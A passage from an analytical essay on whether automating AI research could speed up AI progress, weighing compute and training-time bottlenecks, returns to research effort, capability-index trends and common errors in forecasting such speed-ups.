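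The 900-fold increase comes from a scenario in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered this scenario in March 2024. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. With the equal weights in the table, their range corresponds to an elasticity between 0.5 and 1. But five guesses are weak evidence, and Forethought thinks its interviewees mostly represent people who expect fast progress.

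They disagreed about how much better experiments would help. One thought people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits any further improvement. Another suspected a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case an AI that could find more of them would gain a lot. One counted an experiment as having a bug if it answered a misguided question, and thought avoiding all such experiments would save a significant amount of compute.

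### Small runs in place of large ones

Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers can learn from small models what would work in large ones. If they can learn it from runs a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that using small runs doesn't change their conclusion if AI is no better than people at extrapolating from them. But an AI that kept improving at this could run more and more tests on the same chips.

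Researchers already predict how well a large model will perform from a series of much smaller ones. But one of Forethought's interviewees noted that some methods only work at a large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so someone who had tested it only on those earlier models might have dropped it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the initial training on text by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale. Over five years, that compounds to nearly 100-fold at the largest scale and less than eightfold at small scale, so small tests would have missed most of the improvement. However, researchers may have found more methods that work at large scale because companies kept building larger models. If compute had stopped growing, they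 might have looked for different methods.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that better software alone probably couldn't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say that nobody knows whether they have to.

### Adding feedback

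Chan and colleagues also review estimates of the *return to research effort*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, a return above 1 means progress accelerates. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

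Training time could limit how much faster research speeds up AI progress. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a company can't use a new model for research until it's trained. Suppose each generation takes nine months of research and three months of training. If research becomes ten times as fast, the cycle shortens from 12 months to 3.9, a speed-up of 3.1. Unless training also gets shorter, the speed-up can't exceed four, however fast research becomes. Chan and colleagues say companies might get round this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training or by training more efficiently, but that it's unclear how far either can go.

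*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay between when AI improves and when that improvement leads to better research. A forecaster who ignores the delay will predict that each generation of AI helps build the next before anyone can use the earlier one.

### Has AI progress sped up?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is close to the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. A sustained doubling of that trend would be about 28 points a year. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

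Smaller accelerations are harder to rule out. In six months, the usual trend adds 7 points and progress at double speed would add 14. Progress at 1.2 times the usual speed would add 8.4, and a difference that small from the trend could easily be normal variation between models. AI could also have contributed to progress even if the index has risen at a steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading companies' staff doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If ideas are getting harder to find, even a steady pace takes more and more research effort, and AI may now supply part of it.

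They try to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. They assume that tripling efficiency has historically taken three times as much research effort, so those 7 points would have to triple research effort. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

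The gain so far looks smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If that were true, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, each point would have raised it by 4%.

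The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes a return to research effort of 1, while Chan and colleagues use estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%. At the highest estimate, a fourfold productivity gain would just meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much faster algorithms improve when models get better. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view of the uncertainty seems right to me, but the same evidence gives no reason to start a forecast from a multiplier of 5.

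### Common errors

A forecast can easily count the same gain twice, once as better taste in choosing experiments and once as speed. If an AI finishes a project three times as fast because it needs a third as many runs, multiplying the two figures gives a ninefold gain when the real one is threefold. Survey figures can cause the same error, since engineers who say that AI makes them four times as productive may already be including better choices of experiment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids one form of double counting by separating how much research AI can do per unit of compute from how many research tasks still need a person. But it leaves out compute for experiments, so its results can't show whether the need to run experiments would slow progress.

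Forecasters also sometimes treat the share of work that AI does as a measure of how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reports that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If that work had taken 26% of the calendar time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code produced is an even poorer measure. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the capabilities index rose at nearly its usual rate.

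A large gain in one part of AI development may also produce a much smaller gain overall. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to produce growth spurts, which end when the part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

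Averaging speed-ups across projects causes a similar error. If one 100-day project becomes 1.6 times as fast and another becomes 14.7 times as fast, the average speed-up is about 8. But a team that has to finish both, one after the other, needs about 70 days instead of 200, so it is only about three times as fast. Adding up the days and calculating the speed-up from the total avoids this error.
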